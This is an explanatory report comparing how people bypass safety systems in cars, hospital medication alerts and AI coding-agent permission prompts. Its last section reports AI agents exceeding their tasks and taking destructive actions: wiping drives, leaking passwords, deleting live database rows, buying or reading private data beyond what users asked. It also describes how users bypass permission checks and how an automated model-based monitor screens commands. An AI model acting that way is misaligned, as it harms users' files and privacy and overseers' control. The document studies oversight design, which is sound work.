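In the study by Cox and colleagues, most newer cars from the participating manufacturers either did not let drivers turn off emergency braking or turned it back on at the next start. Only 293 vehicles let a driver turn it off or reduce it to a warning and kept that setting after a restart. The Ford F-150 pickup was one exception, because its owners may fit a snowplough in front of the sensors. Emergency braking was on in 93 per cent of the 293 vehicles, though it was off in 14 per cent of the F-150s. Drivers apparently accept a system with great control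 over the car if it rarely uses that control.

### How many crashes the systems prevent

Estimates of how much emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes are high and fairly consistent. Smy reports a US study that found a 46 per cent reduction, and IIHS found a 49 per cent reduction for one Nissan model that had both the warning and the braking. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) cites a much lower international estimate of 10.7 per cent, though it also covers crashes at intersections.

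The evidence on lane systems is less settled. Cox and colleagues give reductions of 3 to 11 per cent for warnings alone and somewhat larger ones for lane keeping. Haghani and colleagues cite 19.1 per cent for lane keeping, and the IAG study found up to 40 per cent fewer sideswipe collisions. In the IIHS data on the Nissan, however, lane keeping had no significant effect on lane departure crashes. Speed warnings have the least direct evidence. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that audible speed warnings would cut fatal crashes by about 5 per cent if most cars had them.

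Some of the systems that drivers switch off are not protective. Haghani and colleagues cite an estimate that links adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, to 8 per cent more crashes, possibly because drivers rely on it too much or pay less attention. Several of the surveys nevertheless include it as a safety feature.

Most of these estimates compare cars that have a system with cars that don't, whether or not the driver had left it on. They therefore measure protection in practice, the product of efficacy and use, and already include the loss from switching off. That makes it possible to estimate the loss:

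1. IIHS found in 2017 that lane departure warning reduced single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes by 11 per cent.
2. Around that time, about half of such systems were on. If the other half prevented nothing, the warning prevented about 22 per cent of these crashes when it was on.
3. IIHS calculated that fitting the warning to every car would have avoided nearly 85,000 police-reported crashes in 2015, according to the Cars.com article *Studies find lane departure, blind spot warning systems work*. With every system on, the figure would have been about 170,000.
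4. Switching off thus cost as many crashes as the warning prevented. If 87 per cent of drivers had left it on, as in the 2023 check, it would have avoided about 148,000 crashes, and the loss would have shrunk to 22,000.

The calculation assumes that drivers who switched the warning off would have benefited as much as those who kept it. They might have benefited more, since people who seldom signal hear the most alerts and may be less careful in other ways, or less, if they would have kept ignoring the warning. The 11 per cent figure is also the top of the range that Cox and colleagues give. Starting from a lower figure would reduce the number of crashes that the warning could have prevented had drivers left it on, but that number would still equal the number prevented.

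A widely reported estimate from the insurer IAG is much less suitable for measuring the harm caused by switching these systems off. IAG estimates that driver assistance could prevent about 7,850 of Australia's 40,000 serious road casualties a year, but only if every vehicle had the systems and every driver used them. Much of the benefit would therefore come from replacing old cars.

### Turning systems back on

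European Union rules let drivers switch off certain assistance systems, but only until the next time the car starts. Passingham lists four systems that must be on whenever a new car starts: speed assistance, drowsiness and attention warning, emergency braking, and emergency lane keeping, which should act only when the car is about to cross a solid line. DGUV notes that most of the EU's requirements have applied to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024.

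This raises $b$, the effort of bypassing in the user's sum. If switching a system off takes five seconds, a driver who makes two trips a day spends about an hour a year doing it. The rule also stops drivers from switching a system off permanently after one bad experience. Operators in the German factories often left a guard bypassed long after the task that required it, whereas a car that resets itself limits the bypass to one journey.

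A reset doesn't address the driver's reason for switching the system off, and it can be irritating in itself. It may also work badly with controls that don't separate functions. Passingham reports that in many cars, turning off ordinary lane keeping also turns off the emergency function. A driver who only wants to stop the wheel tugging on a narrow road then also loses the function that intervenes before a head-on crash.

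### Marking down systems that annoy

Safety ratings can also help by making assistance systems less burdensome to use. But Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them stars, used to give cars points simply for having certain systems. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, complained in 2023 that manufacturers had fitted poor systems "just to get the points". Insurers' assessments had a similar effect. An engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, told Passingham that a car set up to intervene sooner is more insurable but also more annoying to drive.

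Euro NCAP's tests have included much more driving on real roads since January 2026. DVR reports that Euro NCAP now also rates how gently systems intervene, including the force of lane keeping corrections, so that drivers will accept them. ANCAP, Euro NCAP's Australasian counterpart, made a similar change. Under its protocols for 2026 to 2028, cars lose points if lane keeping steps in too quickly and aggressively, according to caradvice99's *Why 60% of Aussies hate this crucial car feature* (2026), a repost of an article from the motoring site Drive. ANCAP also checks how accurately cars read speed signs on local roads and passes the data to manufacturers.

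Penalising early intervention is somewhat risky, because the American drivers preferred lane keeping that acted sooner. A manufacturer could earn a better score for gentleness with a system that corrects too late to be useful. It would probably be better to penalise abrupt and needless corrections than timing alone.

### Which approach works better

No study has yet compared the two policies. A check like the IIHS one could not evaluate the European rule, because nearly every car would leave the garage with its systems on. Researchers would need records of each trip. To evaluate the new ratings, they could compare how often owners switch lane keeping off before and after a software update that makes it gentler. Manufacturers have already made changes that would allow similar comparisons. Smy reports that Leapmotor recalibrated its systems after complaints that they were too sensitive, and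 that Mitsubishi made the driver monitoring in its Triton pickup less sensitive.

Speed warnings give the best available hint about how defaults affect use. According to Mazda's manual for one 2017 model, the factory setting displays the speed limit but leaves the warning off, and 22 per cent of the Mazdas that Cox and colleagues checked had the visual warning on. Honda delivered over half of the relevant models with the warning on, and 78 per cent of those Hondas had it on. Other differences between the brands could account for some of this gap, but the gap fits the finding by Redmiles and colleagues that people tend to stay with their first choice.

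The same data suggest that defaults can achieve only so much. Across brands, 70 per cent of cars had a visual speed warning on, but only 14 per cent of those that could sound an audible one had it on. Audible warnings reduce speeding and work better than visual ones, which are easy to miss. Cox and colleagues suggest starting with a visual warning and adding sound only if the driver keeps speeding, which EU rules already permit. They also suggest setting the threshold as a percentage over the speed limit. In a 25 mph street, a warning set at 11 per cent over the limit would sound at about 28 mph, whereas a fixed allowance of 10 mph would let a driver reach 35 mph, a speed much more likely to kill a pedestrian.

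## Medication alerts in hospitals

The software that clinicians use to order drugs logs each medication alert and the clinician's response. According to these logs, clinicians override most alerts, and more than nine in ten at some hospitals. Reviews of patients' charts suggest that clinicians are usually right to override them.

### How an alert interrupts an order

When a clinician orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record, including allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function. If the order and record together match a rule in its drug database, the software shows an alert. A *passive* alert is an icon or flag that the clinician can ignore. An *interruptive* alert stops the order until the clinician responds.

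Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe three kinds of allergy alert at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital:

- A *definite match* means that the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug itself, such as penicillin.
- A *probable match* means that the patient has a recorded allergy to another drug of the same class. An order for codeine triggers one if the record lists morphine.
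- A *possible match* rests on a looser link between two drugs that might provoke the same allergy, such as the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim.

In all three cases the clinician can accept the alert, or override it and pick a reason from a menu, such as "Essential therapy, will take precautions". One override may take only seconds, but clinicians can get a great many alerts. In two Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

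### Where "49 to 96 per cent" comes from

In a 2006 review of 17 papers, van der Sijs reported that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of medication alerts. Articles often cite this range, but each end of it comes from a narrow finding.

The 49 per cent figure comes from *Improving allergy alerting in a computerized physician order entry system* (2000), which followed one ordering system for five years. The override rate for definite allergy matches rose from 49 to 73 per cent in that time, so the lower figure was already out of date when the paper appeared. The 96 per cent figure comes from *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003), which covered five practices in Boston rather than a hospital. That figure covers only alerts for drug interactions of medium severity. The same doctors overrode 89 per cent of high-severity interaction alerts and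 85 per cent of low-severity ones, so they did not consistently respond more often to more serious warnings.

Some alerts in the review fared much better. In one hospital system, clinicians overrode only 27 per cent of alerts about serious overdoses.

Later override rates mostly fall near the top of the range. Lin, Payne and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that clinicians in a US veterans' health system overrode 88 per cent of critical interaction alerts in 2001 and 87 per cent in 2006. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an override rate of 92 per cent for 7,098 interaction alerts in a large hospital. The rate for all alerts in the two Saudi hospitals was 95 per cent. In Birmingham, clinicians overrode 98.9 per cent of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

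These rates are imperfect measures even of what clinicians did. Some doctors cancel an order when the alert appears and then place it again. A simple log would record this as an acceptance, so *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. Logs can also miss useful responses. If a doctor heeds a warning by ordering an extra blood test but keeps the drug, the log shows an override. In a survey reported in *Clinicians' Assessments of Electronic Medication Safety Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman, 2009), 63 per cent of clinicians said that in the previous month an alert had led them to do something other than stop or change the prescription.

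### Whether the overrides were right

Someone has to check an override against the patient's chart to find out whether it was right. Two clinical pharmacists did this for 2,448 overrides made between July 2016 and April 2017 in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They applied criteria set in advance for each type of alert, such as whether the patient had taken the drug before without a bad reaction. They worked separately and agreed in 92 per cent of cases.

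The pharmacists judged 81.6 per cent of the overrides appropriate and the rest inappropriate. The software issued many alerts in error. If a doctor stopped one blood thinner and ordered another, the software could still list the first as active and warn about the combination. Paracetamol orders set off allergy alerts for patients whose recorded allergy was to a pill combining paracetamol with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone.

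Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides. Reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts linked 56 of these to an *adverse drug event*, an injury from a medicine, but considered only four of the links definite. There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. In the one life-threatening event, a clinician had overridden an alert about adding the antidepressant trazodone to the antiviral ritonavir, in a patient whose heart tracing was already abnormal. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later, though the drugs were only a possible cause.

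The sixfold difference may overstate the harm from inappropriate overrides. Most of the serious events were a lengthening of the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical timing. This lengthening can precede a dangerous rhythm. The reviewers counted any value above 500 milliseconds as an event, and the pharmacists' criteria for judging overrides included the patient's starting value. An override for a patient who started close to 500 milliseconds may therefore have been more likely both to be judged inappropriate and to be followed by an event.

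Clinicians in these units overrode 88.5 per cent of all alerts of the types under study. Combining this with the pharmacists' verdicts gives a rough idea of how many warranted alerts they heeded:

1. Of 1,000 alerts, clinicians accept 115 and override 885.
2. If 81.6 per cent of the overrides are appropriate, 722 are right and 163 are wrong.
3. If every accepted alert was warranted, there were 278 warranted alerts, and clinicians heeded 115 of them, or 41 per cent.

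The true share could be lower, because clinicians may have accepted some needless alerts. The pharmacists also reviewed only a tenth of the alerts, a sample the researchers selected partly for the severity of the possible harm. Still, clinicians can miss more than half of the important warnings even when four out of five of their overrides are right.

Other reviews give broadly similar results. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* summarises another intensive care study, in which almost 90 per cent of overrides of maximum-dose alerts were appropriate. In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68.2 per cent of 496 overrides were appropriate. That lower figure is unsurprising, because the study sampled the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and the practices had already screened out many unimportant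 alerts.

An adverse event after an override doesn't prove that the override was wrong. Three studies in the review by van der Sijs found adverse events after 2.3, 2.5 and 6 per cent of overrides. In the study with the highest rate, reviewers considered none of the events preventable, because the clinicians had good medical reasons for giving the drug.

These reviews assess the clinician's decision, not how the clinician reached it. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread is bypassing the system, but reviewers would still rate the override appropriate whenever the alert was needless. The best direct evidence of bypassing comes from clinicians' own accounts. In one survey that van der Sijs cites, 22 per cent of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. Doctors in Birmingham told Masud and colleagues that they often knew when a needless alert was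 coming and picked a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the menu's default.

### Three accounts of alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the usual medical term for clinicians' declining attention to alerts. Researchers variously attribute it to too many alerts, too many irrelevant ones, or too much repetition of the same alert. If the number of alerts is the problem, a hospital may have to give up some useful alerts as well as the needless ones.

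Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites, who described three problems with alerts. Some doctors found that interpreting alerts took too much time and effort. Some dismissed alerts unrelated to their current task, such as a prompt to update a resuscitation plan when they had opened the chart for another reason. Others had read an alert carefully at first but later recognised it by its title or colour and clicked it away. One compared the work to "whack-a-mole". A mistake or a new role could make a doctor attentive again, but the habit of dismissing alerts tended to return.

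Newton and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue is a continuum rather than something a doctor either has or lacks. Doctors who struggled to interpret alerts complained mostly of frustration and lost time, while quick dismissal raised more concern about missing important information. Yet many doctors who quickly dismissed alerts did not feel fatigued. Surveying doctors only about whether alerts tire them could therefore miss quick dismissal, which is the more dangerous habit for patients.

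Alert volume is the explanation for overrides with the weakest evidence. Van der Sijs found no relationship between the number of alerts per order and the override rate, though few studies reported both. In the survey by Weingart and colleagues, 37 per cent of clinicians complained of too many alerts, but 58 per cent complained of alerts about drugs the patient no longer took.

The evidence gives more support to the explanation that clinicians override alerts because they are irrelevant. In Birmingham, only 9.7 per cent of allergy alerts were definite matches. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52 per cent the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians overrode 97.1 per cent of alerts about kidney function, and half of those in the reviewed sample concerned routine electrolytes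 such as potassium. They overrode only 2.3 per cent of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. The researchers thought these alerts were the most specific to the patient.

The Birmingham override rates varied little with the relevance of the alert, which suggests that clinicians were not judging each alert on its relevance. They overrode 98.7 per cent of alerts for definite matches and the same share for possible ones. The rate was 98.5 per cent for allergies with potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 per cent for the rest. Masud and colleagues suggest that overriding may have become automatic. Clinicians could have formed the habit with irrelevant alerts and then extended it to relevant ones.

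The effect of repeated exposure is harder to isolate. In another set of allergy alerts, clinicians overrode 89.7 per cent of repeated alerts and 77.4 per cent of first-time ones. But a repeated alert is also more likely to be irrelevant, because the patient may have taken the drug safely since the first. A doctor who thought carefully about every alert could therefore still override more of them when the patient had already taken the drug. In the Boston practices, the odds of overriding were almost 18 times as high for renewals as for new prescriptions. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* likewise found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97 per cent lower if the patient had taken the drug before.

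Growing desensitisation may not fully explain the five-year rise in the override rate from 49 to 73 per cent. Clinicians kept overriding alerts for the same drug-allergy pairs, and rules that made them reorder narcotics added to the total. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to show the same warranted alert to clinicians who had seen it different numbers of times.

### Fewer and more specific alerts

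The best test of more specific alerts is *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, a Dutch trial by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues. Nine intensive care units switched at different times, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug interactions. This *stepped-wedge* design lets researchers compare units that have switched with those still waiting, so they are less likely to mistake a general improvement over time for an effect of the software.

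The trial included 9,887 patients. Patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the tailored alerts and 35.6 without them. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 18). *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a later review, adds that staff monitored more of the remaining combinations properly and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

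This is stronger evidence than a change in the override rate because it concerns the drugs patients received. A hospital can lower its override rate without affecting patients by deleting the alerts that everyone ignores. But the trial doesn't fully isolate the benefit of removing alerts, because only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand. In the other four, the trial tested the introduction of a selective system.

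At the Boston hospital, by contrast, alerts increased about fivefold after it replaced its own ordering system with a commercial one in May 2015. Staff had spent years tailoring the old system to avoid needless alerts. With the new one, clinicians overrode a significantly larger share of certain types of alert. The timing of the alerts may have contributed to the overrides, because the new system showed them when the clinician signed the order rather than while they were composing it.

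Efforts to reduce alerts often measure only the number of alerts. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) cites the Clickbusters programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in which staff reviewed alerts in ten steps and cut unnecessary ones by 15 per cent. That saves clinicians time, but doesn't show that they pay more attention to the remaining alerts. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52 to 70 per cent of its allergy alerts because the patient had presumably tolerated the drug. They have not tested this, and a record that a patient received a drug does not prove that there was no reaction.

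### Why clinicians accepted a painkiller alert

Clinicians have accepted some specific alerts much more often. Sanford Health, an American health system, introduced alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can raise the risk of side effects such as stomach bleeding. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, report that clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (62.6 per cent). The rate was between 60 and 66 per cent in every year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of the steady decline that desensitisation would produce. But with so few alerts in almost five years, most clinicians probably did not see them often enough to grow used to them.

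Acceptance depended heavily on the patient's history. It was 96.1 per cent for patients who had not taken these painkillers before and 25.1 per cent for those with a prescription in roughly the past 13 months. It also varied between departments:

| Department | Alerts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75 | 96% |
| Inpatient | 462 | 86% |
| Orthopaedics | 371 | 69% |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 48% |
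| Rheumatology | 112 | 43% |

Comparing the 62.6 per cent with the 1.1 per cent acceptance of allergy alerts in Birmingham would therefore be misleading. The largest share of the Sanford alerts came from primary care, while the Birmingham figures come only from hospital wards, intensive care and the emergency department. Doctors can often omit or replace a common painkiller, but they may have no good alternative when treating a critically ill patient. The Sanford alert also removed the drug from the order by default and offered naproxen as a substitute, so accepting the alert was easier than overriding it, which required a decision to keep the drug.

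"Accepted" also covered several outcomes. Clinicians could lower the dose, switch to another painkiller (including an opioid), or drop the drug, which was the most common response at 43 per cent. Massmann and colleagues suggest that some prescribers had reconsidered whether the patient needed a painkiller at all. The study had no comparison group or record of patients' pain, so it is unclear how often dropping the drug was the right decision.

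### What override reasons reveal about distrust

Hospitals often ask clinicians to explain their overrides. Van der Sijs argues that this can make a doctor think again and give the pharmacist useful information. In practice, the reasons clinicians choose from menus provide little information. The most common reason in Birmingham, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", accounted for 42.8 per cent of overrides. Clinicians said the allergy information was wrong in only 0.4 per cent of overrides, even though most of the patients had received the drug before. At six US veterans' medical centres, prescribers rarely entered a reason that would help a pharmacist judge the risk.

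Comments that clinicians write in their own words are more informative. Clinicians at Vanderbilt wrote 85,886 in a year, about drug alerts and many other kinds. Liu and colleagues compared doctors' summaries of the comments on eight of these alerts with summaries by GPT-4, an AI language model. Common reasons were that a colleague had already placed the order, that the patient had declined, or that the user was not on the team responsible for the patient. These complaints are about a particular alert in a particular situation, so a doctor could make them and still trust the system as a whole.

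The comments users write when overriding an alert sometimes expose a fault in the alert rule. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, sorted the alert rules in their hospital system by these comments, and also tried a quick search for irritable words. The comments uncovered malfunctions in 26 per cent of all active rules, which *Cranky comments* treats as a minimum. In one case, doctors kept dismissing a suggestion to give insulin with the remark that the patient was already on it, and investigators found that the rule failed to detect some earlier doses. The doctors were right to distrust these alerts, and training them to trust the alerts more would have made patients less safe.

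Chattopadhyay (2018) argues that alert fatigue alone cannot explain why physicians disregard nearly all computerised recommendations. Medicine has few rules that fit every patient, so doctors may distrust electronic guidance in general and prefer their own experience. Such a doctor would override even a well-designed alert. However, the high acceptance of the alerts for older patients in Boston suggests that this attitude does not determine how doctors respond to every kind of alert.

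### Adding the patient's own data

If clinicians override alerts because the warnings seem too general, adding information about the specific patient should help. A six-month randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient physicians tested whether this made them respond more often when the patient was at high risk. The alerts warned about drug combinations that can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels. One group received the usual alerts, and the other received alerts that also showed the patient's latest potassium level and a measure of kidney function.

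Horn and Hansten report in *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* that the extra data did not reduce patients' exposure to the interaction. They conclude that information alone is probably not enough to change prescribing. Physicians who dismiss alerts by habit may never have read the new figures, while others may have read them and decided that they could manage the risk by monitoring the patient.

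In another randomised trial, of 1,963 clinicians, a more demanding alert about the blood thinner warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers did no better than an ordinary passive one. Clinicians who had to respond to the customised alert dropped the order in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for those who saw the passive one.

There is also little evidence for longer explanations. Clinicians say they want easy access to more background information, but van der Sijs reports that they seldom read it and that nobody had shown it made them respond to alerts more often. The Sanford painkiller alert explained how the patient's genes affected the drug, but it also removed the drug by default, so the explanation may have contributed little to the alert's high acceptance.

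## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI language model connected to tools that let it work on a computer. The developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model reads and edits files, runs commands, checks the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The agent has the same access to the machine as the developer, so a wrong command can delete personal files or publish a password. Many agents therefore prompt the developer for approval before taking a risky step. Fifteen of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed work this way.

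Developers approve almost all permission requests, much as clinicians override almost all medication alerts. One experiment with coding agents also measured how often people approve a command they should refuse, by presenting every participant with one.

### What a prompt costs

A single task, such as restructuring login code, can trigger dozens of permission prompts, according to Wang and colleagues. For each one, the developer has to leave other work, read a command and predict its effects while the agent waits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

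Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people as they answered prompts from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. The median decision on a conventional prompt took 16.3 seconds, so fifty prompts would take nearly 14 minutes. For the user, reading a prompt for 16 seconds is worthwhile if more than about one prompt in 2,200 would otherwise cause ten hours of damage. A developer who has answered thousands of harmless prompts may believe that harmful ones are even rarer than that.

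### How users answer

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. However, they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval.

The contrast suggests that users pay attention to an agent's questions when doing so seems worthwhile. A plan concerns what the developer wants done, and rejecting a bad one saves work. A permission prompt shows one command out of many, most of them safe. But the 97 per cent approval rate is not proof that users approve without reading. Plans may be wrong much more often than commands are dangerous, and if nearly all commands were harmless, a developer who studied every prompt would still approve nearly all of them.

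Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, text commands that control a computer. About half of active command-line users had also written their own rules for letting shell commands through, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. As in the surveys of drivers, such figures overstate how often people avoid the prompts. Users started 25 per cent of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

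Bypassing also rises with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

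Watching an agent is a weaker safeguard than it appears from the interruption figures. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). An interruption may also come too late to stop a deletion. The people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start, in which case experience changed their behaviour less than it appears.

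### The experiment with a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were joining a coding study, that they would work in a test environment, and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command had no effect. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

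Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, an automated check by a second AI model that the company was about to make the default. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6 per cent), barely more than auto mode alone.

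Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the hospital logs, because these commands were dangerous no matter when they appeared. But fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Testers who clicked quickly would have got through more prompts, so the late commands may have gone mostly to people who had never read closely.

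Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result. Even if testers had kept refusing at the early rate of 17 per cent, they would have approved five out of six dangerous commands. They may have been in the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or may not have thought the prompts mattered in a test.

That second possibility is the main weakness of the experiment. The testers had none of their own files or projects at stake, so the harm $h$ they had to weigh was close to zero, and it made sense to approve everything and finish the task. Developers would probably refuse more often on their own machines. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

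Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default, and had a commercial interest in the result. Clearly dangerous commands may be especially well suited to an automated check, which can recognise the danger without working out what the user wanted. These problems are unlikely to reverse a gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 per cent, but they make its exact size a poor guide to real work.

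Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and had an AI model grade the harm. Of these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag in each mode, because they cover only flagged sessions.

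### Careful developers and unread prompts

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how they review code and approve actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

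Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing code and answering permission prompts are different kinds of task. Code stays on the screen after the agent writes it, so the developer can return to it later. To answer a permission prompt, the developer has to predict the effects of an action, often in the middle of other work. The survey supports this a little. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which list every line that changed, less often approved four types of risky action without reading the prompt. Perhaps a diff gives them something concrete to check, but people who read diffs may also be more careful in general.

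Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about accidents is unlikely to make developers careless. Those who had heard of problems may watch the agent's work instead of reading its prompts, or the survey may have missed some other difference between the groups. The result does not support the idea that warning developers about the risks would be enough to make them review actions closely.

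These figures are self-reported by developers, and approving a familiar command without close review can be reasonable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they always recognised such requests, skimming the rest would do little harm.

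But just under half of users said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. Deadlines also mattered. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the generated work and shipped it once it passed a test.

Salerno and colleagues conclude from this that systems that learn a user's preferences from earlier approvals should not assume that a developer who has clicked "allow" fifty times wants the same action approved in future. The developer may have clicked because they were tired or in a hurry, and a system that treated those clicks as evidence of trust would permanently allow the action.

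### Prompts that do not say what will happen

Even a developer who reads every prompt may not learn enough to answer it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 were confirmed incidents, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or software weaknesses. Some agents had wiped whole drives or leaked passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the damage was irreversible.

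User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show the command but not its effects on the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but a developer who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Neither reading the prompt more carefully nor trusting the prompting system more would reveal a problem in that code.

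Zhong and colleagues found that the AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the surrounding software contributed to 218, so it would be wrong to blame inattentive users for most of the damage. The reports also cannot show how risky it is to turn the prompts off, because nobody knows how many sessions caused no damage.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They split 80 volunteers evenly among four prompt designs and asked each person to approve or deny 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copied the full invoices into a file and later asked to send that file to the auditor. The recipient was permitted and the file name looked harmless, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by connecting the request to the earlier steps.

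| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 32 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 44 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 43 |

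Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it better is uncertain. After adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the conventional one. With the last design, fifty prompts would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. The participants had nothing else to do, and half of their requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to read the prompts. A developer who sees one dangerous request in a thousand might give up on the longer prompt sooner than on the short one. The longer prompt has a higher efficacy, $E$, but its effect on use, $U$, is unknown.

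AI coding agents often display a *reasoning trace*, a written account of what they are doing and why. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1 per cent of respondents sometimes stopped reading it early or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following it closely would turn him from someone who benefits from AI into someone who maintains it. Yet 57.9 per cent of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make the important actions easier to find, since simply showing more can make oversight harder.

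### Rules that users write themselves

Asking users once in advance should burden them less than asking about every action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participants had set, and seven were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond those tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

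One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model approved eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | AI model screened actions first | Users' own rules |
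|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

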